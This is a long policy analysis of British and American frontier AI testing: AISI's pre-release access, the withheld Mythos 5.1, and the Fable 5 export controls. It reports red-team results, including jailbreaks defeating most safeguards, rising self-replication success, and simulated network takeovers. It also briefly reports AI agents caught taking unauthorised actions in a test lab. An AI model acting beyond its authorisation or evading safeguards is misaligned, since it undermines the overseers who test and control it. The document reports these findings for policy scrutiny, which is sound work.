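Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the scientific report Britain commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the commitments. But he said in a British government press release, quoted by Tech Monitor, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Published thresholds would at least give a regulator something to enforce, because a legislature could require companies to follow their own frameworks without first deciding how much risk is too much.

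## Did companies keep giving the UK access to unreleased models?

Several leading developers kept sharing unreleased models with AISI, though nothing obliged them to. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, and the White House asked American developers to let US agencies test new models before the British did. British ministers negotiated renewed access in October.

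### The dispute of April 2024

Less than six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading developers had not let AISI test their models before release. Google DeepMind was a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". One difficulty is that developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so outsiders either test an unfinished version or have only a few days with the final one. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to dealing with a separate tester in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

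Others said the report was wrong. The argument was hard to settle because it mixed two questions. The first was whether companies had broken a promise. They had not broken the Bletchley statement as written, because it named no models or dates, but Sunak's talk of "priority access" had led people to expect more.

The second question was whether AISI was getting any unreleased models. It had said in February that it was, without naming them. Politico could still have been right, because AISI's statement would have been true even if only one company had given it access. Neither the government nor the companies published a list that would have resolved this.

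In June 2024, Anthropic announced that it had given AISI its new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release, and that the institute had shared its test results with its American counterpart.

### The testing record to January 2026

AISI tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Both totals can include models that were already public, so they do not show how often companies gave early access.

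Two tests in late 2024 are better evidence of continued access. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their results. For Sonnet, they looked at biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and found that publicly known jailbreaks got past most of the safeguards they tested. o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%.

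The public report on Sonnet came out four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the one on o1 came out 13 days after OpenAI launched it. The companies had the findings in time to act on them, but customers deciding whether to use either model on launch day did not have them.

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, renamed the institute and narrowed its remit to security, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies.

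AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report that December, based on two years of tests. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with a model's help than with the internet alone. Success on AISI's tests of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

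The report combined results to show trends, which helped readers follow the technology but made it nearly useless for checking on a particular company. In January 2026, a parliamentarian used a parliamentary question to seek that company-level information. Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and the parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models.

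Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied for the government that it "does not give a running commentary" on which models it has received or is testing, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of models under test would reveal companies' launch plans, but he could have answered for models already on sale. Embarrassment is about the only penalty for refusing access in a voluntary scheme, and the government removed it by not saying which models it had received.

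### Claude Mythos Preview and the warning to British boards

AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, got far more attention than its earlier work. Anthropic had limited access to an industry group called Project Glasswing because the model was skilled at hacking. AISI tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

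Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Still, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* also reports that the model did better with more computing power, and that AISI tested it in controlled conditions, giving it explicit instructions and access. The same week, ministers Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis published an open letter telling British companies to treat cybersecurity as a "board-level priority".

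### Washington asks to go first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, again to approved partners only. The following week, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given it to AISI before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute. British officials reportedly feared that American AI companies more widely were turning protectionist.

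The government did not criticise Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quoted a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who said that AISI worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release just the previous week. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, about the report. Burnham agreed that AI threatened national security but said it could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

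An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) summarises the report and what followed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, "because they're American companies".

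The request put American testing first, so a long American review could use up all the time before launch. AISI would then be testing a product that was already on sale.

Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Who confirmed it by name | What rests on unnamed sources or press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release | The Cabinet Office | |
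| AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, who acknowledged the lack of access | Comparable US organisations did get it |
| The White House asked to test new models first | Nobody | An unnamed US official explained the request to Politico, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Nobody | Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it |

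The last claim is likely but unproven. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access. The US official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, so the request may well have predated the launch. But Anthropic declined to comment, and Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the model came out.

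Other explanations fit less well. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's policing of online speech, but Bloomberg reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either and had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. A general American hold on foreign access explains both cases. AISI had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory in August, but nothing public suggests that Anthropic was retaliating.

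### The reversal of 12 October

On 12 October, Narayan, whom Burnham had promoted to the cabinet as AI minister, announced that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this, and credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Stan (2026) notes in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the *Telegraph*, which first reported the change, said Narayan had lobbied for it.

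He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said a country that depended on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The announcement gave Britain no right to any model, and it came too late for Britain to test Mythos 5.1 early, as American organisations had been using it since 1 September.

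Some evidence from December suggests that cooperation had continued. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes results AISI published for GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which for closed models normally requires the developer's help. OpenAI was therefore probably still giving AISI more access than an ordinary customer gets, although the results do not by themselves show that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

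The test was harder than the one in April. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The models started without any login details and had to take control of the part of the network that held research data. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

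AISI listed many reasons for caution. No human or AI defenders were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked recent security patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on the same range, so it is hard to attribute the improvement between models to these weaknesses.

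### What the tests changed

AISI has had its most direct effect on safeguards, as in its work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Protection appears to have improved elsewhere too. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

It is unclear how much AISI contributed to this improvement. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and attributed the large differences between systems mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences. A company that takes safeguards seriously is also more likely to invite testers in, so its better results may reflect its own priorities more than the tests. AISI saw more limited progress in open-weight models.

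British organisations also got warnings they could act on. After the December results, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks unaided. He advised organisations to patch flaws within hours rather than days, and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. AISI had found that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, so he expected anyone to be able to download models with comparable hacking abilities during 2027.

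Haigh could give this warning without controlling any release. A government that cannot stop a dangerous model can still use the months before others copy it to strengthen hospitals, banks and its own departments. This chance to prepare may be the most valuable thing Britain gets from early access, which is why losing a few weeks matters. But it only helps if organisations follow the advice, and a letter to company boards cannot ensure that.

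AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), reported the institute's findings to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI might build more capable AI without any human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement.

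Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, the next day. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported that the directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted another passage, in which they wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

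The warning was based partly on the length of hacking task that models could complete alone. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, that length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. Over a year, the length grows about 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five.

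Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and told MPs he was "extremely relieved" to have appointed a cabinet minister for AI, a step he had at first doubted. He was responding to both the letter and a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. Burnham said the attack appeared to have used AI tools. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised" about AI.

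### No known release delayed by AISI

No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of AISI's findings. OpenAI released GPT-5 while it was still patching one of the institute's jailbreaks. AISI keeps most of its findings confidential, so a developer may have quietly moved a launch by a few days. But AISI and the companies both like to publicise their successes, and a postponed launch would have been an impressive one.

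The companies themselves decided on the two best-known pauses of autumn 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of concerns its own researchers had raised. Anthropic later postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

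Both companies had been working with outside testers for years, which may have influenced their staff's standards, but that is much weaker leverage than an official telling a company to wait.

### Does a tester need legal power?

After the Mythos 5.1 report, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and urged governments to make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the episode a "worrying precedent". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British plan relying on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious".

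Defenders of the voluntary system reply that companies give AISI access because its work is good and they trust it with their secrets. This argument has some merit. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) told an audience at Imperial College London that AISI has over a hundred technical experts. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the annual budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's. A developer that shares a model gets free testing from skilled attackers, and may prefer that they find a serious fault before a criminal does.

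But events in September exposed a weakness in this reply. If Politico was right, AISI lost access because the US government asked the companies to hold back, not because anyone doubted the institute's skill or discretion. Trust between a tester and a developer gives little protection against a request from the developer's own government.

In his October speech, Narayan compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that new laws need expert institutions behind them. The comparison also weakens his case, because the 1833 Act let inspectors enter a mill without the owner's consent, while AISI has experts but no equivalent right.

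A British law might not have given the UK access to Mythos 5.1 either. Parliament can most easily attach conditions to products offered in Britain. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, suggested to ITPro that the government make transparency a condition of operating in the country. Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so a rule triggered by a British launch would not have covered it. A broader rule, covering any model from a company that does business in Britain, could have required Anthropic to defy the US government in order to comply.

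A law could do more for ordinary commercial models. If Parliament required developers to give AISI 20 working days with a frontier model before selling it in Britain, companies that now share little would have to comply or give up British customers. Ministers would not need to request voluntary access before each launch. British users would get models later whenever a company launched elsewhere first. The law would be easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind, which has its main offices in London and has cooperated without one.

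Some of the companies now want testing to be mandatory. Amodei, whose company withheld Mythos 5.1, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block commercial releases and internal use. He was proposing general rules for frontier developers, not a British power over American ones, but his support makes it harder for ministers to argue that mandatory testing would necessarily drive the companies away.

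### The law that ministers kept postponing

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In November, Kyle said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and make AISI independent of ministers. MLex, in its headline on the first 16 tests, described the institute as testing "ahead of statutory powers".

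The government never produced the bill. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. In December, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued that "competing priorities" had held up the manifesto promise and called for AISI to become the regulator. Work on the bill lapsed under Keir Starmer, and Burnham inherited an institute with no more legal power than it had in 2023.

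His government's position has been unclear. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, on 23 September 2026 that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's party conference soon afterwards, he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he justified this by arguing that Britain lacks the data centres and energy to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

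John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan's argument overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner, and developers may train on material they own or license. The argument also doesn't address the main problem, which is that Britain's exposure comes mostly from models that companies train abroad. A rule against training models in Britain gives AISI no access to those. Narayan was firmer on 12 October, when he told an audience at Imperial College that "we will legislate wherever necessary".

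MPs have since pressed for more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI risks. The missing measures include statutory powers for model access, the power to stop, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting, and controls on training and on models that companies use internally.

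Burnham did not adopt that programme at the Liaison Committee on 30 November. He called for international agreement on four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and confidence that AI serves the public and is kept from bad actors. He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he "has asked" companies to be transparent and is "offering" AISI's help with independent evaluation.

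The same announcement promised £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. It also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill extends to data centres, but the measures Burnham described would not require developers to submit models for testing. By convention, the government replies to a select committee's report within two months, so its answer on statutory access is due in January 2027.

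## What could Washington do to stop a model, if not through the reporting rule?

The US government can use export-control law, which restricts what American companies may provide to other countries and to foreign citizens. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

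The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected customers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the Commerce Department's action as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department relied on a 2018 statute rather than Biden's defunct reporting duty. Lawyers disagree about whether that statute covers using a model over the internet.

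### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch and received its approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).

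Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, officials feared that foreign military intelligence services could use the models for hacking.

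The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply, but it objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

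The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the report did not show that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

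On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

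In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company reports that the classifier stops the technique Amazon found in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and the service passes these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would assign technical staff to help government testers, provide computing power for their work, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It also offered to work with officials and its competitors on a common voluntary standard.

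Anthropic adds that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the suspension.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for particular exports. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, can make it binding immediately, without publishing a rule or seeking public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

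The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler explained to a House committee in July 2026 that BIS does not need their approval for an "is informed" letter. He confirmed that no interagency review had preceded the Anthropic letter.

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on was Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. Wilful violations of the Act carry up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act, so Anthropic had good reason to comply before raising objections.

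The same section of the Act also sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. In a letter published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed this process and, if not, what entitled it to skip it.

The other provision, Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported abilities gave this fear a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using the provision to restrict every foreign person in every country.

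Even if both provisions applied, Anthropic would need a licence only if it was exporting something. The government therefore has to show both that the law covers the model and that letting a foreigner use it counts as transferring it.

Export law covers "technology", defined roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any product for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary information. A model's weights fit the definition better. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

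The transfer is harder to establish. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Handing a Chinese colleague a secret chip design clearly counts. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights.

BIS's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, had treated remote use of software as outside export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. The essay calls the government's likely reading "a considerable stretch".

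The government's best reply may be that a foreign company could acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It could do this through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that is very hard for people to read. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source. If the possibility of such laborious reconstruction doesn't bring object code under the rule, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should bring a chatbot under it.

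In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government and separates three things it might be trying to control.

| What the government controls | Why it might count as an export | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself, and foreign employees may handle them | They stay on Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users never receive them |
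| Dangerous answers | An answer could be information needed to build or use a controlled product, such as a hacking tool | Lutnick restricted whole models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | A foreign user could extract the model's abilities or obtain a dangerous answer | BIS had long said that remote use of software was not an export |

Rozenshtein doubts that remote use alone is an export, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay expresses the same doubt. But Rozenshtein thinks the government could defend a complete ban as a precaution if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers. The letter's legality would then depend partly on how well the filters worked, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

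In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of American technology. Critics of the letter took the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have that power. It is some evidence, but not proof, because legislators sometimes write into law powers that an agency already claims.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the restrictions struck down. The department lifted them a week later. That probably made a ruling less likely, because courts are reluctant to decide disputes that have ended. No court is known to have decided whether the letter was lawful.

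### Did the same power exist in 2023?

On paper, Washington already had the power to stop a model through export controls. The Export Control Reform Act was five years old when Biden signed his order, and the rule on military intelligence had been in force since 2021. BIS was also using letters to restrict the AI industry before the order. In August 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China.

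BIS would also have faced the same legal objections, because its opinions on remote software were already public. No known model in 2023 had hacking abilities like those of Mythos 5, so officials had less reason to try. They also appear to have considered existing law insufficient for model weights, since the Biden administration later wrote a new rule to cover weights.

A report under the 2023 order could have triggered such a letter. Suppose a developer had told the Commerce Department in 2024 that its next model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. BIS, which handled those reports and also sent "is informed" letters, could have used the test results to support a finding that the risk of foreign military use was unacceptable. The law on confidential submissions might have complicated this, but a private letter to the company that filed the report would reveal nothing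 to outsiders.

The order did not link the two steps, though, and an official would have had to decide to use a separate law in a new way. The gaps in the reporting duty would also have limited what officials could do, since they could not have acted on a report that came too late or that nobody had to file.

In 2026, the warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the researchers' findings to officials. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". A reporting duty would have given officials regular test results from every covered developer, so they would have had less need for tips from a company's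 business partners.

An export letter is also an awkward way to stop a release. Anthropic could legally have kept serving American citizens and permanent residents if it could have identified them. A developer that checked its users' passports might have kept most of its American business. The letter didn't stop American employees from using the models inside the company, or stop Anthropic from training a larger one.

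A letter would be even less useful against an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. Reddie notes that this is why the Biden rule on weights did not cover such models.

### How voluntary testing grew in the United States

While it held these coercive powers in reserve, the government was building a testing system that depended on companies' consent. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover all frontier developers or require the institute to publish its findings.

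Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then, Anthropic's first Mythos model had convinced many officials that AI could soon find software flaws faster than defenders could repair them. Trump had been about to sign an order on the subject but postponed it because companies feared overregulation.

Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids or banks. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

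The order also excludes mandatory licensing and preclearance, so it let officials look at a model but gave them no power to withhold permission. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. When the department lifted the controls, Lutnick used the language of prior approval, writing that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

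Trump's order covers a narrower set of dangers than Biden's did. It defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber abilities, and does not treat biological weapons or loss of human control the same way. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests, after which the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models qualified.

A test based on ability avoids the main weakness of Biden's compute threshold and gives officials more relevant information. But they get it later, because nobody can run the test until the model exists. If the tests are secret, a developer also can't be sure whether its next model will qualify.

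The Congressional Research Service identifies further weaknesses. A major developer could refuse to take part, the definition could leave out important models, and 30 days might be too short to find a model's risks. The order relied on existing budgets, and storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract hackers.

The administration had finished its voluntary testing framework by 3 August, an official confirmed to CBS News without giving details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had not released the document or disclosed how it would measure models or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A company may know privately what the government expects, but the public cannot check whether officials treat competitors equally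 or whether a developer has followed the agreed procedure.

### The September accord

On 29 September, after months of reports about AI agents breaking into computer systems, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of control that each company promised: monitoring its models during training and use, having an internal team check those controls, hiring an independent auditor, and having an independent board committee supervise the arrangements.

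Unlike the June framework, the accord applies controls both during training and after release. These controls are meant to catch biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and to stop models from accessing systems their developers did not intend them to use.

But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the accord gives government testers no new right to see a model. The accord is voluntary, and its text says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". Trump called the approach "tremendous self-policing". His administration, like Biden's in 2023, did not explain how it would check compliance.

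The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A statute setting the same standards for everyone would give developers a reason to follow them that carries less antitrust risk.

### CAISI's money and independence

Voluntary testing gives the government useful information only if the government has people who can do the tests. By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with Trump's instruction that officials stop using the term "artificial intelligence". It had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That summer, BIS had asked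 Congress for $301 million for enforcement alone, about 30 times CAISSI's annual budget.

The centre lost two directors in 2026. The first was out within days of being hired in April, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, was running it temporarily. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

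Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or a favoured company. Supporters reply that such a tiny centre may get more money and attention by working closely with the president's staff.

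Closer ties could help the centre, but only if outsiders can still see its conclusions. Kessler told Congress that CAISI, not BIS, was responsible for the Commerce Department's technical assessments of frontier models, so its judgement could help decide whether the department switches off another product. If the centre no longer publishes its findings and its staff answer to the White House, developers and the administration will both have little chance of proving whether a restriction was political.

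The centre might also lose influence to the auditors that companies hire. Logan Koepke of the civil rights organisation Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies relied on their own systems and outside evaluators. A private auditor can be highly skilled, but its client can limit its access or replace it. Government testers aren't paid by the company, but in a voluntary system they still need it to give them access to the model.

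### Does the threat make companies cooperate?

Kessler linked the two approaches at the July hearing. Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure.

There is some evidence that this works. Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Anthropic offered to expand its cooperation, and in September it apparently agreed to a White House request to keep a new model from British testers until Americans had examined it.

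But OpenAI may have had other reasons. It described the limited release as a short-term step while it helped the administration develop the testing procedure. Anthropic had already been sharing models for nearly two years, and Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous releases just days before the letter. The threat may have made both companies cooperate more, but neither was refusing before. There is no public example of a developer that did not want to share its model and changed its mind because of the letter, which would be more useful evidence.

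The first objection to relying on the threat is that it is arbitrary. The Commerce Department has not published the level of hacking ability at which it will restrict a model, so developers cannot know in advance whether their models will be acceptable. The four House members asked whether similar models had the same abilities, whether officials had tested them in the same way, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than pay for more enforcement.

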